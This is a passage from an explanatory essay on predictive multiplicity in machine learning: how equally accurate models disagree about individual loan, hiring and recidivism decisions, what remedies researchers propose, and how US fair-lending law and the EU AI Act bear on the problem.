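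Drawing a new model at random for each case spreads the refusals around. Creel and Hellman favor this for hiring and lending, whereas Black and colleagues suggest it for frequent, low-stakes decisions such as which advertisement to show. The drawback is that one lender can give different answers to two people with identical records. Random drawing can also reduce accuracy, although Creel and Hellman expect little or no loss. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tested it with pools of 25 good models on four datasets. It was about 1% to 4% less accurate, in relative terms, than averaging the models' predictions, while a majority vote was within 1% of averaging. Accuracy may therefore be a reason for a lender to combine its models instead of using any one of them.

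Black and colleagues suggest that in markets such as lending and hiring, each firm could draw one model at random and keep it. Each lender would then treat identical applicants alike, and different lenders could still disagree. But an applicant may remain stuck with an unlucky draw at one lender, and the benefit of differing decisions disappears if the lenders all buy their model from the same vendor.

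Resolving doubt in the applicant's favor shifts the harm to others. A lender would have more defaults, and in Catalonia the equivalent rule missed more people who later returned to prison. The rule also becomes more lenient with every model added to the set. If the set had no restrictions, the lender would have to approve everyone, because at least one model would approve each applicant.

All four rules require a developer to train several models. In their paper on individuals, Ganesh and colleagues note that this can be impractical for large systems, such as those that assess video interviews.

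Black and colleagues believe that any of their three methods helps restore justification, because someone has to consider the options and record why they chose one. This makes the choice non-arbitrary in their sense, but not necessarily good, since a lender can carefully document a bad reason.

### What lay people prefer

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 US adults for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* to find out how the public judges such remedies. Each participant considered one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumors, putting employees on probation or giving airline passengers better seats. Participants rated its fairness, learned that a second model performed equally well but gave different results in some cases, and then rated its fairness again.

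Participants' overall ratings did not change significantly. On a seven-point scale, their confidence that the decisions would be good and fair fell by 0.12 points, and their comfort with using AI at all rose by 0.13. They then chose repeatedly between pairs of remedies. The table shows how often they picked each remedy when it was offered.

| When the two models disagree | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
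| Train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| Give the person the good outcome | about 58% |
| Keep using the original model | about 42% |
| Give the person the bad outcome | about 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 27.9% |

Participants preferred keeping the original model to choosing at random, although someone who faces a single decision cannot predict the outcome in either case. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may value the predictability and accountability of a fixed model. This finding is at least a practical problem for philosophers who regard lotteries as fair, because an institution that used a lottery would have to persuade the people affected to accept it.

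The strong preference for human experts is harder to interpret. Survey participants read that each AI system worked well because it usually agreed with human experts, which made the experts the standard of correctness. They were not told how often experts disagree with one another. They also judged imaginary cases rather than model disagreements about themselves. Human review would also be expensive, because with the linear classifiers for COMPAS, reviewers would have to decide 44% of cases. Meyer and colleagues suggest using more complex models to reduce the number of disputed cases and sending people only the disputed cases that remain.

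### When the number of places is fixed

A lender can resolve doubt in applicants' favor by making more loans, but an employer with ten openings cannot hire everyone recommended by at least one model. Hiring one person means turning away another. Jain and colleagues use the term "allocation multiplicity" for cases where many selections are equally good, as measured by the share of selected people who are qualified. For example, if 25 applicants are qualified for ten jobs, an employer can choose ten of them in more than 3.2 million ways, all equally good by this measure.

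Comparing accurate models reveals only a few of these possibilities. In a smaller example, six of ten candidates are qualified, there are five places, and a model's top five include four qualified people. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six qualified candidates and four ways to pick one of the four unqualified candidates, so 60 selections would do equally well. Two models can reveal at most two of them. Adding models may not help much, because employers usually pick the highest-scoring candidates and every model may give the same qualified people low scores. In a case study of places in a healthcare program, the models missed many less discriminatory selections and continued to exclude the same people.

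The case for deliberately choosing at random is stronger when places are scarce. Suppose there are 100 places, every acceptable model selects the same 90 people, and the models disagree about which of 30 others should get the last ten places. Under any rule, 20 of those 30 will miss out. A lottery would give each of them a one-in-three chance, and the organizer could explain to the losers why they lost. Some survey participants seem to have reasoned the same way. Ten proposed a random choice before Meyer and colleagues showed them any options, and five of those ten were considering airline seat upgrades.

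However, the employer cannot hold a lottery over all 3.2 million good selections, because it does not know in advance which 25 applicants are qualified. It still has to use predictions to decide who enters the lottery, so a qualified person whom every model underrates would not benefit.

### Can the disagreement be removed?

Before treating a disagreement between models as a tie, a developer can check whether one model predicts worse for the people in dispute. Haghighat and colleagues do this with pairwise reconciliation, a method that builds on earlier work by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein. They find the two models that disagree most on a set of cases held back from training. Among those cases, they take a group for which one model gives clearly higher probabilities than the other, and use the known outcomes to determine which model predicts worse for that group. They then shift the worse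 model's predictions towards the actual outcomes and the average prediction of all the models. They keep the change only if it reduces the model's error on the group, then repeat with other pairs. They apply the same shift to new cases if the two models disagree about them in the same direction.

Haghighat and colleagues counted two models as disagreeing about a person when their predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.05. Across the four datasets, reconciliation reduced the rate of disagreement by 91% to almost 100%. Its accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower (on COMPAS) to 2.6% higher than the accuracy from averaging the original models.

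These results weaken the premise that the competing models are equally good. Two models can have the same overall accuracy while one is clearly worse for a particular group, and a lender that chose between them at random would ignore evidence it already had. But some of the agreement comes from the method itself, which pulls the models towards the pool's average. A different pool might produce different predictions.

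Reconciled models can also agree on a wrong prediction. Haghighat and colleagues measured how closely predictions match the outcomes of similar people, and pairwise reconciliation alone reduced the error by only 1% to 5%. If all the models make the same mistake about a group, the method does not correct it, because it only corrects disagreements.

Outlier correction, an optional step, reverses the recorded outcome of a training case when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. In recidivism data, some people with no recorded new offense would be counted as reoffenders because the models confidently predicted they would reoffend. This improves the data if the original record was wrong, but if the record was correct, it removes evidence that the models were wrong about that person.

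## What can affected people, auditors and regulators require?

Marx and colleagues argue that people who receive conflicting predictions should be able to contest them and have a say in which model the developer uses. To do either, they must know that equally accurate models disagree about them. The explanation that US lenders must give refused applicants doesn't include this.

### What a refused borrower learns

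Lenders give their reasons in an "adverse action notice" under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may just list "length of residence".

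Suppose a lender uses a model that gives a lot of weight to length of residence, and it rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model that relies on payment history would have approved. A notice that lists length of residence is accurate and lawful, but the applicant cannot tell from it that the other model would have approved them. A lender that trained only one model doesn't know this either.

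Even with one model, the reasons a lender gives depend partly on how it picks them. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. The table gives a made-up example.

| | Length of residence | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average among those who just passed | 18 | 22 |
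| Average among all applicants | 20 | 32 |

The main reason for this applicant's refusal depends on which comparison the lender uses. The applicant falls furthest behind people who just passed on length of residence (8 points, against 2 on payment history). When the lender compares them with all applicants, the largest gap is in payment history (12 points, against 10 on length of residence).

To contest the choice of model, an applicant would need to know something like the share of acceptable models that would have approved them. Regulation B does not require lenders to calculate this. A right to contest every prediction on which acceptable models disagree could also cover many people, such as 44% of those in the COMPAS data. A narrower right might apply only when, say, at least a quarter of the acceptable models would have approved the applicant.

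Giving individuals a say in model selection is harder, because switching to a model that helps one applicant may hurt another. It would be more practical to consult applicants' representatives about the selection criteria before anyone knows which applicants each model favors.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor who has only the deployed model and its past decisions can compare approval rates between groups and test how changes to an applicant's details affect the prediction. Accuracy is harder to check. As Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, a lender may wait years to find out who repays, and usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

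The deployed model alone also gives no indication of what else the developer could have used. For that, the auditor needs more evidence.

| Additional evidence | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Training data and code | Whether retraining produces other models of similar accuracy, and how they would decide the same cases |
| Record of the models the developer tried | Which alternatives the developer knew about, and how each one treated different groups |
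| Dated selection criteria | Whether the developer set its criteria before seeing the results, and then followed them |
| Several models' predictions for each person | Whose predictions conflict, and whether staff reviewed those cases |

Black, Raghavan and Barocas warn that a developer can also use the choice between equally accurate models to hide intentional discrimination. Such a developer may keep incomplete records, so it helps if the auditor can retrain the models independently. Frohnapfel and colleagues think retraining may be feasible in an audit because it works with any type of model, though the auditor would also have to vary the training data to find most of the disagreement between the models.

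### A consistency check for individual predictions

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses "auditing" in a narrower sense, to mean an automatic check that selects which predictions to send to a human expert. The check can fail by letting a wrong prediction through, which the paper calls audit risk, or by sending a correct one for review, which it calls audit cost.

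One consistency score combines two measurements from a small group of equally accurate models. The first is how far the group's combined prediction is from the cut-off between the two outcomes. The second is how much each model's prediction changes when the model's internal representation of the case is altered slightly. A case scores low if the combined prediction is close to the cut-off or the individual predictions are unstable, and cases below a chosen score go to an expert.

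Ideally, the check would average all the models in the Rashomon set, but an organization can usually run only a few. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about stability, a case that scores highly with the full set will very probably also score highly with a small group of its models. This probability rises quickly with the size of the group and the number of small alterations tested.

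They tested the method on language tasks and on tabular data classified by fine-tuned language models. Groups of models let through far fewer wrong predictions than a single model did, but sent moderately more cases to experts. Small groups typically sent fewer correct predictions for review than the full set did, but missed more wrong ones.

This check could help a hospital or lender decide which cases its staff should examine. An outside auditor cannot use it to determine whether the developer had a good reason for choosing its model. The check can also miss errors that all the models share, and the calculation of risks and costs assumes that the human experts are right.

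### Can a group demand a fairer model?

US discrimination law gives some people a way to challenge the choice of model itself. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it causes an avoidable disparity between protected groups, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Laufer and colleagues describe three steps, which might work as follows in a lending case:

1. The applicant shows that the lender's model produces a disparity, such as approving 60% of men but only 45% of women.
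2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults accurately.
3. The applicant shows that another model would meet that need equally well with a smaller disparity.

Multiplicity makes the third step easier in principle, because equally accurate models can approve different shares of each group. But applicants rarely have the data they would need to find a less discriminatory model. Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, therefore argue that companies should have to search for one. They think an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They also argue that a company cannot call its model "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have produced a fairer one.

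They propose that courts require a company defending its model at the second step to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before it used the model. They also propose new regulations requiring companies to search for less discriminatory models and use them.

This duty would protect groups but would not necessarily help the person who sues. A fairer model might raise the approval rate for women from 45% to 55% and still refuse the woman who brought the case. A man whose refusal depended on an equally arbitrary choice would have no claim if the model caused no disparity against a protected group he belonged to.

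### How much fairer can an equally accurate model be?

If two groups repay at different rates, a perfectly accurate model must approve them at different rates. Laufer and colleagues show that this conflict between accuracy and reducing disparity arises only for models that are already very accurate, so it would not support a lender's argument that any reduction in disparity makes a model less accurate.

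Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another would repay. A perfect model would approve 60 and 40. To equalize the approval rates, a lender could refuse 20 applicants in the first group who would repay, leaving 40 approved in each group. Its decisions would then be right for 180 of the 200 applicants, or 90%. So if a lender's current model is right about 80% of those who would repay and 80% of those who would not, an equally accurate model with equal approval rates is possible in theory. However, this calculation uses the true outcomes, which a lender does not know in advance, so the lender may be unable to build such a model.

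Finding the model with the smallest disparity can also take an impractical amount of computation, even for a lender with complete information about its applicants. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. But they also prove that such a lender could efficiently find a model with a disparity as close to the smallest as it liked. A law that required only a search for significant improvements would avoid most of this difficulty.

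A greater problem for courts is that past data alone cannot establish that one model is better than another. A claimant could construct a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid and, among newer applicants, approves the same share of each group. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for judging future applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in the future and to have significantly less disparity. They give no formula for "reasonably", but suggest that courts be wary of a proposed model that is much more complex than the original.

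### Does a fairer model stay fairer?

To test this, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of each type of model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest disparity on an evaluation set, and measured its disparity on a test set of different people.

On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen models were still fairer on the test set. Their disparity in selection rates was lower than the average of the 100 versions by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more useful by the researchers' measure, which rewards correct approvals and penalizes wrong ones, but logistic regression became less useful.

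On the much smaller German Credit dataset, the search produced no statistically significant reduction in disparity. The original models had little disparity to remove, and the small sample made any improvement harder to detect.

The people used to test the models came from the same datasets as the people used to train them, so the Adult result is evidence that a fairer model can stay fairer for new people from the same population. But a lender's applicants may change after it starts using the model, and it would have to keep measuring approval rates to find out whether the improvement lasted.

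The experiment also affects how auditors should read a developer's records. With random forests on the Adult data, the chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on the test set only 30% to 37% of the time. An honest developer will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to punish companies merely for considering and rejecting such a model.

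Courts also have to decide whether to judge a lender's choice of model with hindsight. Suppose two models look identical during development, the lender picks one, and data from later applicants show that the other would have been fairer. It seems unfair to blame the lender for something it could not have known, but it also seems wrong to let it keep using the less fair model. A court could judge the original choice by the data available at the time and use all the data to decide what the lender must do next. Laufer and colleagues see reasons for both standards but leave courts to resolve the conflict.

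### US law after the 2026 changes

As recently as 2024, the CFPB was among the regulators that told companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives. It has since reversed its position on disparate impact and now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims in lending. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, published on April 22, 2026, removed the "effects test", the agency's name for disparate impact, from Regulation B. The new text reads, "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The change took effect on July 21, 2026.

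The CFPB argues that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race and sex but lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination laws. It also worries that lenders, to avoid liability, might start considering race or sex when they design their policies. Opponents point to the law's history, including a 1976 Senate report under which courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices.

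The new rule still prohibits intentional discrimination, including using a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic to help or harm a group. Records of how a lender chose its model may therefore still be evidence of intent, even where the lender has no duty to look for a fairer model. Lenders must also still send adverse action notices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, followed on August 7, 2026 with a policy statement announcing that it would no longer pursue disparate impact claims "in any context". It will continue to bring cases of intentional discrimination under ECOA. The housing and justice departments had also rejected disparate impact claims or stepped back from them, according to *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

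These agencies cannot settle what the statutes mean, because that is for the courts. The table shows the position under the main federal laws.

| Law | Main area | Are disparate impact claims possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Yes, under a 1971 Supreme Court ruling |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment | Yes, according to a plurality of the Supreme Court in 2005 |
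| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including home loans | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| ECOA | All credit | Not according to the CFPB; the Supreme Court has not decided |

Someone refused a mortgage may therefore still have a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but someone refused a credit card would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA. Even if the court agreed, the applicant might not get compensation for past decisions, because ECOA protects lenders that follow the CFPB's official interpretations in good faith.

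State discrimination laws also still apply, because the CFPB's rule interprets only the federal statute. These laws vary in what they cover and whether they allow disparate impact claims. Laufer and colleagues cite January 2025 guidance from New Jersey's attorney general as one example of officials telling companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued to overturn the changes to Regulation B. They filed the case in the federal district court in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. They are challenging the end of disparate impact liability and the rule's changes on discouraging applicants and on special lending programs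 for disadvantaged groups.

### Does the EU AI Act require information about individuals?

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, medical devices and access to essential services. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that develop the systems. The organizations that use them, such as banks or hospitals, are called deployers.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to report more than overall accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the technical documentation for authorities must include the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires providers to give deployers similar information "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues infer that providers should assess how well a system performs for each individual, and propose measuring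 this by how much equally accurate models disagree.

Their measure is the conflict ratio, the share of models that are in the minority for a given person. If $n_1$ models predict one outcome for person $x$ and $n_0$ predict the other, the ratio is

$$c(x)=\frac{\min\{n_0(x),\,n_1(x)\}}{n_0(x)+n_1(x)}.$$

The conflict ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 30 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse, the ratio is 0.3. If only one model differed from the other 99, it would be 0.01, but both cases count equally towards ambiguity. Frohnapfel and colleagues also propose counting only the people whose ratio is above a chosen threshold.

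Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that a provider keep a small number of alternative models and give deployers a tool that calculates the ratio for each new case. The calculation uses only predictions, so deployers can do it before anyone knows the true outcome. A bank could then send applicants with high ratios to a human reviewer. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that using the ratio this way goes beyond deployers' current duties. The proposal also does not require the bank to tell applicants their ratios, so it would not by itself help them contest a refusal.

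A provider could lower the ratios by choosing alternative models that are very similar to one another. The ratios also depend on the tolerance, which is how much less accurate than the best model an alternative may be. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed up to ten percentage points in their main experiments, compared with one point in the main results of Marx and colleagues. Regulators would have to set common rules for choosing the models before they could compare providers' ratios.

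There is a good case for reading the Act more narrowly. Article 13 and Annex IV both refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but Frohnapfel and colleagues omit the words about groups when they quote the phrase. A provider could argue that the Act requires it to report accuracy for relevant kinds of people, such as older patients, because it cannot know which individuals a deployer will assess. It could add that agreement between models differs from accuracy.

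The separate mention of "persons" gives Frohnapfel and colleagues some support, but the Act does not specify how to choose those persons or mention disagreement between models. The researchers present the conflict ratio as one possible way to comply, and they question whether a provider's tests on particular individuals would reveal much about the different people a deployer assesses. The narrower reading seems easier to defend as a statement of current law. Much will depend on the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the Act, because authorities will presume that providers who follow those standards meet the requirements the standards cover.

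The Act originally scheduled most duties for high-risk AI systems to start in August 2026 or August 2027. The European Commission later proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards were late, so those dates may no longer apply.
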